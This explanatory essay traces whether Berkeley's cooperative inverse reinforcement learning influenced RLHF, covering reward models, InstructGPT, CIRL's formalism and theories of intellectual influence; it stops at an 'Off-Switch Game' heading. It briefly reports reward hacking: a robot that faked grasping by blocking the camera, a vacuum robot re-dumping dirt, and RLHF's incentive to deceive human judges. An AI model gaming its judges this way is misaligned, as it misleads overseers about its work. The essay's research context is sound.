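# Did Berkeley's theory of assistance games influence reinforcement learning from human feedback?

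## Learning from human feedback and the two research groups behind the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on human judgments. People compare a system's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method came to public attention in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it said it had trained this way.

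The method's origin is less clear. In June 2016, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a theory of machines that do not know what a human wants and find out by cooperating with that human. In June 2017, six researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published the experiments that later work on chatbots extended. People disagree about how much the theory influenced the experiments, and following the dispute requires some knowledge of the method.

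### Reward functions and the trouble with writing them by hand

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment the agent reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

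That scoring rule is the *reward function*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its action, for instance "heater on below 70, off otherwise". At the start the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the agent repeats the choices that led to more reward more often, and the policy becomes sensible. A person has to write down what counts as success, but doesn't have to tell the agent how to heat a room.

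A reward function for a thermostat takes one line to write. Writing one is much harder for most of what people want from machines, and small mistakes can have odd results. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for the action of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to clean up some dirt, dump it back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. The robot is working correctly, but its reward function counts acts of cleaning, and the designer wanted a clean floor. A different reward would prevent this particular behavior, but the designer would have to notice the problem first.

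The usual remedies can add to the problem. A reward that arrives only when the whole task succeeds often gives an agent too little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that these additions tend to reward behaviour that merely accompanies success. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent collects high reward without doing what the designer intended.

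OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing that year's experiments, compares two ways of training a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function with separate terms for backward rotation, height, joint motion and backward sliding, and the robot trained with it did flip. A second robot, which learned from about 900 human judgments and had no hand-written reward, flipped more elegantly, and the judgments took less than an hour of one person's time. This is only one task, chosen by the people who invented the method, who also judged which flip was more elegant. Still, the method seems well suited to goals like this one, which a person recognises at a glance but struggles to put into a formula.

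### Demonstrations, ratings and comparisons

*Reward learning* is the general term for methods that infer a reward function from evidence people provide. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists the forms of evidence in use, including demonstrations, numerical evaluations, ratings and preferences between pairs of behaviours. These require different things from the person, and much of the later argument about the methods' origins depends on which form of evidence each one used.

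With demonstrations, a person performs a task and the machine infers what the person was trying to achieve. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Russell proposed in 1998 and Andrew Ng and Russell developed in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that earns a high reward under a given reward function, by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, assuming that behaviour is good or nearly good. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer that the person values coffee.

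The approach has known weaknesses. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A machine that learns from a mediocre demonstrator also has trouble doing better than mediocre, and people do not always behave as they would like a machine to behave. Some tasks are impossible for people to demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's.

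With ratings, the person doesn't have to perform the task, only watch the agent and score what it does. An early example was TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. As Lambert describes it, humans repeatedly scored an agent's actions, and the system learned a model of the scores, which then guided its choice of actions. In principle, each human score could go straight to the agent as its reward, but modern agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and it is impractical to have a person watch all of it. Once a model has learned to predict the person's scores, it can supply them most of the time instead.

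Comparisons require even less of the person, who sees two pieces of behaviour or text and says which is better. Each answer carries very little information, but giving it requires no numerical scale and no skill at the task. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reviews work from 2021 in which people also stated how strongly they preferred one behaviour, and these graded answers gave better results than plain comparisons.

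Reward hacking is still possible with human feedback, since an agent can exploit the judge's errors as well as the programmer's. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges see depth.

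### RLHF on language models

After its initial training on web text, a language model is better at continuing a document than at answering a question. Lambert gave a large model at this stage, Meta's Llama 3.1, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about state governors, gambling legislation and fragments of calendar data. A model that had been through RLHF and related training replied with only Bush's name and his dates in office.

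The standard recipe for getting from one kind of model to the other comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The work had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
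2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers that the models had produced. The researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much the contractors would like the answer.
3. The language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, with no human looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

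In the terms of the thermostat example, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the reward model replaces the reward function. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, optimising against it hard enough will produce bad answers that score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty, which has no counterpart in the thermostat example and grows as the language model drifts from its starting point.

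Only the second and third steps, fitting a reward model to human judgments and training a policy against it, are RLHF in the strict sense. The first step imitates demonstrations directly, without inferring the reward function behind them, so it is not inverse reinforcement learning either.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In a preliminary experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the models had simply learned the tastes of the people who graded them. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. By January 2022 the InstructGPT models were the default on OpenAI's paid service for developers, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).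 OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, having trained it with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

RLHF is now only one of several methods developers use to train a model after its initial training. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers that can be checked for correctness, as in mathematics. This newer form does not need a model of human preferences and is not part of the dispute over RLHF's origins.

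Kaufmann and colleagues observe that the term "RLHF" came into use only around 2021 and 2022. The 2017 paper that people now cite as the founding reference used an older term, *preference-based reinforcement learning*, which refers to academic research on training agents from rankings or comparisons. Searching for the first paper to use the term "RLHF" would therefore miss every candidate for the method's origin.

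### Russell's circle at Berkeley

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook the vacuum robot comes from. He helped found inverse reinforcement learning, and by the mid-2010s he was one of the most senior academics to argue publicly that advanced AI could be dangerous if it pursued the wrong objective. In 2016, he and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, presented their theory under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). It describes a game in which a human and a robot both aim to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Such games later became known as *assistance games*.

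The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) came shortly afterwards. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (CHAI, 2016), a notice dated 29 August, announced a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. Russell led the center, with Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley and four other computer scientists at Cornell and the University of Michigan. CHAI describes its goal as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Conn's report on the launch, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), gave CIRL as an example of the research to expect.

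The CIRL paper is only two months older than the center. Russell told Conn that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, had funded the group's earlier work. Any influence Berkeley had on the 2017 experiments would have come more from a few people and their ideas than from the center, which was less than a year old at the time.

Open Philanthropy made the grant because it expected the center to make it easier for researchers to enter AI safety, let those already in the field spend more time on it, and make the subject part of mainstream machine learning. It also estimated a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of the funder's technical advisers. Its stated reasons did not include a new way of training commercial AI systems, so the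 grant's success does not depend on how much Berkeley contributed to RLHF. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years.

### The safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown of OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. On 12 June, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) presented it in the post *Learning through human feedback* as the first result of a collaboration between the two laboratories on technical AI safety. OpenAI published its own post a day later. In the experiments, simulated robots and Atari-playing agents learned from human comparisons of short video clips.

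The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers began from much the same worry as the Berkeley group. Leike and colleagues wrote that getting a goal "even a bit wrong" could lead to dangerous behaviour, as the vacuum robot example shows. At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors responded by defining a game and proving results about its best solutions, which they illustrated with a small simulated example. The OpenAI and DeepMind researchers instead built a learning system and tried to reduce the hours of human work it needed, to the point where people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Two of the six, Christiano and Leike, later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

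### The order of events

- **1998 and 2000.** Russell, and then Ng and Russell, set out inverse reinforcement learning.
- **From about 2008.** Knox and Stone develop TAMER, which learns from human ratings. In 2011 two groups independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning.
- **June 2016.** Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell publish CIRL. CHAI opens in August.
- **June 2017.** Christiano, Leike and their co-authors publish the 2017 paper.
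- **2019 to 2022.** Researchers at OpenAI apply the method to language models, first to continue text in a given style (2019), then to write summaries (2020) and to follow instructions (2022).
- **November 2022.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Credit for the method is disputed because the Berkeley theory appeared a year before the 2017 paper and addressed the same problem, while the academic work on ratings and comparisons was even older and looks more like what OpenAI and DeepMind built. The answer affects the case for funding theory. If an abstract game between a human and a robot helped produce the training method behind ChatGPT, that is a strong argument for funding more work like it. Otherwise, the argument has to rest on other results.

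## The rival accounts and what would count as influence

There are three main views of where RLHF came from. The first is that it grew out of Berkeley's theory of assistance games. The second is that it began with the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and their co-authors. The third is that this paper continued academic research on preference-based reinforcement learning, which had begun six years earlier. People who hold these views often mean different things by "RLHF" and by "influence", so more than one view could be right.

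### The claim that RLHF grew out of Berkeley theory

Machine-written wikis assert that Berkeley's research "directly influenced" the AI laboratories, but no first-hand source for this claim has turned up. Few people on the Berkeley side could supply one, because the CIRL paper was the work of one doctoral student, Hadfield-Menell, and his three advisers, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (Filan, 2021). No statement by Hadfield-Menell that RLHF came out of the paper has surfaced. Russell has spoken and written a great deal about his research, and what he has said mostly weighs against the claim.

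In April 2022, three months after OpenAI made the InstructGPT models its default, Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) set out what he called a new model for AI. In this model, a machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is and treats human behaviour as evidence. He contrasted this with the "standard model", in which the machine pursues a fixed objective that its designers assume to be complete and correct. He wrote that many of the settings other AI safety groups explored "can be understood within the assistance-game framework", and that CHAI had shown this formally. This describes the other groups' work but does not establish where they got their ideas. Russell also wrote that CHAI was "in only the first phase" of developing the new model as a practical framework, which suggests he did not think OpenAI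 was already selling a product based on it.

A year later ChatGPT was famous, and CNN asked Russell how such systems work. After describing how a model learns to predict text, he mentioned another phase, "a relatively new thing called reinforcement learning from human feedback", and called this "just a technical term for saying, 'Good dog!' and 'Bad dog!'" He did not claim to be its father. Later in the interview he said that all the technology built so far rested on "putting in a fixed objective", and that researchers would have to develop AI again on a different foundation. So he seems to have placed RLHF among the methods he wanted to replace. (The dog comparison is a loose one. It fits ratings of single actions better than the comparisons OpenAI collected, and it leaves out the reward model.)

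The same month, Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, called the release of ChatGPT a turning point in public discussion of AI. He listed assistance games among CHAI's research areas without connecting them to ChatGPT's training. CHAI depends on donors, and a center would normally use a progress report to claim credit for something this prominent. But Russell had just called for a moratorium on giant AI experiments and may not have wanted credit for ChatGPT, so the omission is fairly weak evidence against the Berkeley account.

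A more recent Berkeley paper, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, calls assistance games "a promising alternative" to RLHF. It argues that RLHF can give a system incentives to deceive the people judging it, and that assistance games remove these incentives. It also concedes that researchers had so far explored such games only in simple settings. The theory could still have influenced RLHF if the people who developed RLHF borrowed from it but left out what its inventors thought most important.

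The first-hand account closest to this view is by a former CHAI intern, who joined the center in June 2017 and worked with Hadfield-Menell. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, the former intern recalls that RLHF had become standard by 2022, but "in a much cruder form than CIRL". No human acted alongside the AI, and the method didn't allow for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The former intern doesn't say that RLHF descended from CIRL, and concludes that formalisms in the style of assistance games "never really saw much traction" and were too hard to apply to large models.

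A milder version of the Berkeley account credits researchers at CHAI with early work on RLHF but doesn't credit the assistance game itself. This is easier to believe, since Russell's 2022 report lists "preference learning methods" among the center's topics. However, the center was so new in June 2017 that most of its researchers' work could only have affected later stages of the method's development.

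### The 2017 paper as a beginning, and as a continuation

Lambert most clearly holds the view that RLHF began in 2017. In the history chapter of his textbook, he calls the paper by Christiano and colleagues "the primary reference" and refers to it as "this work introducing RLHF". He also acknowledges precursors. The chapter starts with TAMER, which he describes as one of the first papers with an approach similar to modern RLHF, and goes on to COACH, another method in which people rate an agent's behaviour. He says that many of today's techniques are deeply related to the early literature on preferences, and that he concentrated on the recent work that led to ChatGPT and did not try to be comprehensive.

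Kaufmann and colleagues date the beginning of RLHF earlier. RLHF "in its modern guise", they write, "has its origin in the setting of preference-based reinforcement learning", which they credit to 2011 papers by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Their best evidence is that "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) uses the older term.

These two histories conflict less than they seem to. Kaufmann and colleagues admit that the older and newer terms are difficult to separate. They write that, in practice, people tend to associate RLHF with reward models and deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks), and the older term with methods that adjust the policy directly from preferences. Some researchers restrict the older term to those direct methods, but others, including Christiano and colleagues, also use it for methods that learn a reward function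 first.

The survey defines the terms by the kind of feedback people give. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers relative judgments: comparisons or rankings of whole stretches of behaviour, and preferences between states or between actions. RLHF covers all of these as well as numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions, implicit signals and natural language. On this definition RLHF extends the older category, and 2011 is a reasonable starting date. Someone who thinks the essential feature of RLHF is a neural network that learns a reward from comparisons and then trains another network would choose 2017. Lambert and Kaufmann could therefore choose different dates even if they agreed on every event in the history.

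Kaufmann and colleagues mention one more precursor, *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, which Christiano introduced in 2016. In this setting an agent receives feedback on only part of its experience. The early discussions concerned absolute scores, so the idea complements the work on comparisons. Christiano, one of the 2017 paper's six authors, was therefore already writing about scarce feedback in the year the CIRL paper came out.

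### How much room the histories give to assistance games

The most wide-ranging history is *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* by Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023). They call RLHF "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains" and go back to 1662, citing the *Port-Royal Logic*'s advice to weigh a good or an evil by its probability as well as its size. They then trace the idea that preferences can be measured through Jeremy Bentham's arithmetic of pleasures and Frank Ramsey's work of 1931. Separately, they trace modern reinforcement learning back to Richard Bellman's mathematics of optimal control in the 1950s. For early work on RLHF itself, they cite the 2017 paper and a survey of preference-based methods from the same year.

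Lambert and colleagues mention assistance games in one sentence, in a passage on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They note that some theorists escape the field's impossibility results by assuming that one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's. They then say that this assumption inspired a line of work in AI safety, and cite the CIRL paper and a later extension to several humans. The CIRL citation is odd here, because CIRL has only one human and so doesn't need to compare people. The sentence does not connect CIRL to the development of RLHF.

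They also make a more telling point, that inverse reinforcement learning gets "little mention" in the RLHF literature even though learning a reward function from behaviour is closely related to learning a reward model. They attribute this mainly to "the engineering path by which a stable approach to performing RLHF emerged". If they are right, the people who made RLHF work were solving a series of practical problems and not drawing on the Berkeley tradition, or at least did not write as if they were. Russell's 2022 report lists Gilbert among CHAI's students and recent graduates, with a Berkeley-era doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology completed in 2021. He would probably have heard a claim that RLHF descended from CIRL if one had been common at the center.

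Lambert reused much of this material in his book. In the chapter *The Nature of Preferences*, he describes RLHF as the convergence of deep learning, the mathematics of control and reinforcement learning, and the study of human preferences in philosophy, economics and related fields. He kept the sentence on assistance games there almost unchanged. The book's history chapter, in the September 2026 edition, does not mention assistance games, and neither does Kaufmann and colleagues' section on the origins of RLHF.

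This silence is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three histories share an author and much of their text, so there are only two independent accounts. Kaufmann and colleagues restricted their survey to feedback that people give interactively, which excludes pure inverse reinforcement learning. All of these writers were mostly tracing techniques, so they could easily have missed a theory that persuaded people to work on a problem but gave them no technique for it. Lambert does touch on motive. In the RLHF Book's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says preferences became the core of RLHF as "the alignment community" looked for ways to optimise for complicated objectives such as human values. The Berkeley group belonged to that community, but so did the researchers who wrote the 2017 paper.

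### Five relations that people call influence

Much of the confusion comes from using "influence" for several relations between an earlier group and a later one. At least five are relevant here, and each needs different evidence.

- *Supplying the method.* The later group takes a procedure, an equation or a design from the earlier one and uses it. The evidence would be matching steps in the two methods, and citations at the point where the later authors explain how theirs works.
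- *Supplying the motive.* The earlier group persuades the later one that a problem matters or that a kind of solution is worth trying. The later group may then solve it in an entirely different way. Introductions, correspondence and recollections are the places to look.
- *Training the people.* Someone studies or works with the earlier group and then joins the later one, bringing skills and habits of thought that may never appear in a citation. Dates matter a great deal here. Russell's 2022 report has Rohin Shah, a CHAI student, taking a job at DeepMind after his doctorate. That could matter for DeepMind's later research, but it came too late for a paper published in 2017.
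- *Redescribing the method afterwards.* The earlier group shows that its theory covers what the later group built. An engineer can describe a medieval catapult with Newton's laws, and the description may be correct and useful, but Newton had no influence on the catapult. Russell's statement that other groups' settings fit the assistance-game framework is of this kind.
- *Descending from a common source.* Both groups draw on something older. Inverse reinforcement learning is one candidate, and the economics of preferences is another.

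Credit is harder to assign if RLHF and assistance games share a source in inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell founded. If the 2017 paper drew on that work, part of the credit would go to Berkeley, but for research from around 2000 and not for the theory of assistance games. The former CHAI intern's essay gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. According to the essay, a naive plan for safe AI in the early to mid 2010s was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour and then train an AI to maximise it. RLHF has the same two stages, but it infers the reward from human judgments instead. CIRL was partly a reaction against the plan, and aimed for a robot that assists well rather than one that first learns the correct reward and then optimises it.

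The strongest form of the Berkeley account, that Berkeley's theory supplied the method, conflicts with Kaufmann's history. A weaker form, that it supplied the motive, fits both Kaufmann's history and Lambert's. The technique in the 2017 paper could have come from academic work on preferences, and the reasons for using it from Berkeley.

### Skinner's conditions and the counterfactual test

Historians of ideas have argued about influence for a long time. The best-known set of conditions comes from Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, in his essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He was objecting to a habit of tracing every thinker to a predecessor, so that Machiavelli influenced Hobbes, Hobbes influenced Locke, and so on, on no better grounds than a resemblance. To say that one writer's doctrine influenced another's, he argued, a historian has to show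 three things:

1. The two doctrines are really similar.
2. The later writer could not have found the doctrine in anyone else.
3. The odds that the similarity is a coincidence are very low. The historian has to rule out that the later writer reached the doctrine independently.

Skinner thought that few claims of influence met these conditions. The second is arguably too demanding, because a person can learn something from one book even though five others contain it. A sincere acknowledgement in a preface should count as some evidence of influence.

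Under the counterfactual test, the earlier work made no difference if the later work would have appeared without it, in the same form and at the same time. This is closer to what a funder wants to know, but the test is vague until someone specifies what to remove and what counts as the same outcome. Removing only the CIRL paper leaves Russell's earlier research in place, while removing his whole career also removes inverse reinforcement learning. A method that arrived two years later, or used ratings instead of comparisons, would count as the same outcome for some purposes but not others.

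An invented case shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose a teacher of mapmaking, Marta, tells all her students that walkers know better than mapmakers what a map should show. Some of her former students open a workshop called North, and others open one called South. North publishes a paper with a mathematical theory of how a mapmaker and a walker should exchange signals when only the walker knows the destination. A year later, South starts selling maps that it improves by showing walkers two drafts and asking which is better. South's founders took the two-draft technique from an old manual on tasting panels. They had also read North's paper, and because of it they opened that year instead of the next.

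On Skinner's conditions, North did not influence South. The workshops share the belief that walkers should be the judges, but South's founders learned it from Marta before North published anything. The workshops don't share a technique. The third condition is harder to apply. It is literally met, because the resemblance is no accident, but Marta's teaching explains the resemblance, and South could have come to the belief without reading North's work.

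The counterfactual test gives a different answer. Without North's paper, South would have opened a year later with the same technique, so the paper affected only the date. Skinner's conditions cannot detect this effect because they concern the content of ideas, and prompting someone to start sooner doesn't change the content. Without Marta, neither workshop might have existed, which would make her more important than either of them.

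Suppose instead that South copied the two-draft method from North's paper, the only source at the time, but Marta was going to teach it to South's founders a month later. North now meets all of Skinner's conditions. By the counterfactual test, North had almost no influence, since South would have had the technique within weeks anyway. Yet South did get it from North, as most people would say. Philosophers recognize this as a standard weakness of counterfactual tests, which miss a real cause whenever something else would have produced the same effect.

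Skinner's second condition will be hard to meet for a claim that the Berkeley theory influenced RLHF's method, because academic papers had described learning from comparisons since 2011. A claim about motive or timing depends more on the counterfactual question, which a resemblance between the two papers can't settle. Answering it requires evidence of what the 2017 authors had read, whom they had talked to, and what they were already planning.

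## The Berkeley theory of assistance games and uncertainty about reward

The Berkeley group built its theory on inverse reinforcement learning, and much of the theory corrects flaws in that older method. The corrections all assume that the machine is uncertain about the human's reward function. This uncertainty can change the machine's behavior a great deal or not at all, depending on the details of the model.

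### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell suggested in 1998 that inverse reinforcement learning could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. It could also help a robot learn a task from a person. The survey explains that a robot might do better to infer the reward than to copy the behaviour, because a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still applies. A learner that has copied a driver's steering on dry roads would struggle on ice, but one that has inferred that the driver wants to arrive quickly and safely can plan again.

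Ng and Russell formalised the idea two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They described the full set of reward functions that would make a given policy optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing one of them. Two require the whole policy. The third, which is more realistic, needs only recorded examples of the behaviour. In all three cases, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones.

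This remedy picks one candidate reward function and discards the rest. A robot could instead keep all of them and give each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir had done this by 2007, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the CIRL paper, so the idea is about a decade older than assistance games.

The CIRL paper starts from much the same naive plan that the former CHAI intern recalled, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in that plan. The first is that the robot would adopt the human's reward function as its own, so a robot that inferred someone's desire for coffee would want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward and letting it learn only what that reward is.

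The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as she would if nobody were watching, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor lesson. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. A good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup. The standard method doesn't allow for this kind of teaching, questioning or practice.

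### The definition of the game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. Its ingredients are:

- a set of *states*, the situations the world can be in;
- two sets of *actions*, one for each player;
- a *transition rule*, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible *reward parameters*, written θ, each of which describes one thing the human might want;
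- a *reward function*, which takes the state, the two actions and θ and returns a number that both players receive;
- a *prior*, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ that both players know;
- a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Both players see the state, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout. At each step, the players choose their actions, see what the other did, and move to a new state. They share the same reward, but the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions it has observed, because seeing the reward could reveal what the human wants.

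In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though no rule requires either. This is because they share a reward, and the human gets more of what she wants if the robot understands her. An earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues also had a helper that infers a hidden goal, but it treated the human as part of the environment, so she had no reason to teach.

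### Why the robot's belief is enough

Cooperative games in which the players have private information are hard to solve in general. Each player's best move may depend on everything it has seen and on what the other player has inferred from its own observations. The known general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem for one agent, a coordinator who sees everything the players see in common, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human follows the rule, and the coordinator learns something about θ from what she makes. The coordinator's problem is a *partially observable Markov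 decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that acts without seeing the whole state. Here the state is just the state of the world plus θ. The paper's first theorem is that the coordinator can match the score of any pair of policies in the original game.

So the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history. Past actions matter only for what they reveal about θ, and the robot's *belief*, the probability it currently gives each value of θ, already contains that information. At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

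The result is limited because the coordinator programs both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible with a real human, though they think the solutions might help train people to be better teachers. A real person and a real robot would have to arrive at compatible policies by themselves, and they leave that problem to later work.

### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then works alone and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

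Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between, and the robot knows this. She makes two staples. The robot can now rule out every value above 1/3. Its belief is spread evenly from 0 to 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, so it expects a paperclip to be worth 1/6 and a staple 5/6. Its options are worth:

- 90 staples: 90 × 5/6 = 75
- 50 of each: 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 = 50
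- 90 paperclips: 90 × 1/6 = 15

It makes 90 staples.

The robot used only the mean of its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is true in general of a robot that works alone after the teaching is over. Its best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. It can't learn anything more, so the spread of its belief makes no difference, and a robot that is unsure between 0 and 1/3 behaves exactly like one that is certain of 1/6. Uncertainty by itself therefore doesn't make such a robot cautious.

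Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her immediately, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. She will make two staples when θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips when it is above. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she gains 4.1 on the robot's turn by giving up 0.02 on her own.

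The same comparison shows when she should make one of each. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92 × (1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 in total. One of each is better once θ passes 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better until 51/92, or about 0.554. The paper's optimal solution has the same limits. A human who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5. So in some games, a person who demonstrates a task as well as she can would teach the robot better by demonstrating it differently.

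### The grid-world experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulation, with a robot moving around a grid where some places were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a program playing the human steered the robot, and the robot's algorithm learned from its steering. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and steered itself. Throughout, the robot used a common form of inverse reinforcement learning that did not account for the possibility that it was being taught.

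The researchers drew 500 sets of reward parameters at random and tried two kinds of demonstration on each. The expert demonstrator maximised its own reward. In the paper's illustration, it goes straight to the best place and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that place is. The teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to make its path more informative, and in the illustration it visits both good areas. Robots that watched the teacher did better on all three of the paper's measures: the reward they lost by not knowing the true reward function, and two measures of how far their estimate was from the truth.

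This is not very surprising, because the researchers had designed the teaching program to suit the way this robot learns. The result doesn't show that people teach like this. In a follow-up, the teacher did best when the robot expected demonstrations to be good but imperfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection could not tell apart the many reward functions that lead to the same best path.

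### What it costs to solve a game

Turning the game into a one-agent problem made it easier to solve, but it was still impractical for all but tiny cases. At each step the coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the human, and a rule assigns an action to each thing she might want. With 3 possible actions and 6 things she might want, there are 3⁶, or 729, rules, and the coordinator can combine each one with any of the robot's actions.

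Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this step. The human knows θ, so given a candidate plan for the robot, including its response to each thing she might do, the algorithm can work out her best action directly. It then needs to search only through the robot's actions, rather than her possible rules, and still finds an optimal solution. The same change lets the algorithm handle a human who makes mistakes, if it has a model of how her choices depend on the value of each action.

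They tried the method on a kitchen game, in which the human wants a particular recipe and the two players add ingredients without talking. With two ingredients and two recipes, the older method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 and 0.11 seconds. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in about a third of a second.

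In some solutions, the human teaches the robot in unusual ways. In one game, both sandwich and soup need bread and meat, but only soup needs tomatoes. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes first. One who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn, because the robot will infer that she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup. The pair made the right dish every time. Robots using inverse reinforcement learning interpreted the human's actions as if she were working alone, and got the dish wrong up to half the time.

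Malik and colleagues acknowledge that these games are still far from ordinary life, and their only evidence that people signal in this way was a pilot study that they call very preliminary. The algorithm also appeared a year after the 2017 paper, so when Christiano, Leike and their co-authors ran their experiments, the Berkeley theory had no method that could solve even a four-recipe kitchen game exactly.

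### The Off-Switch Game

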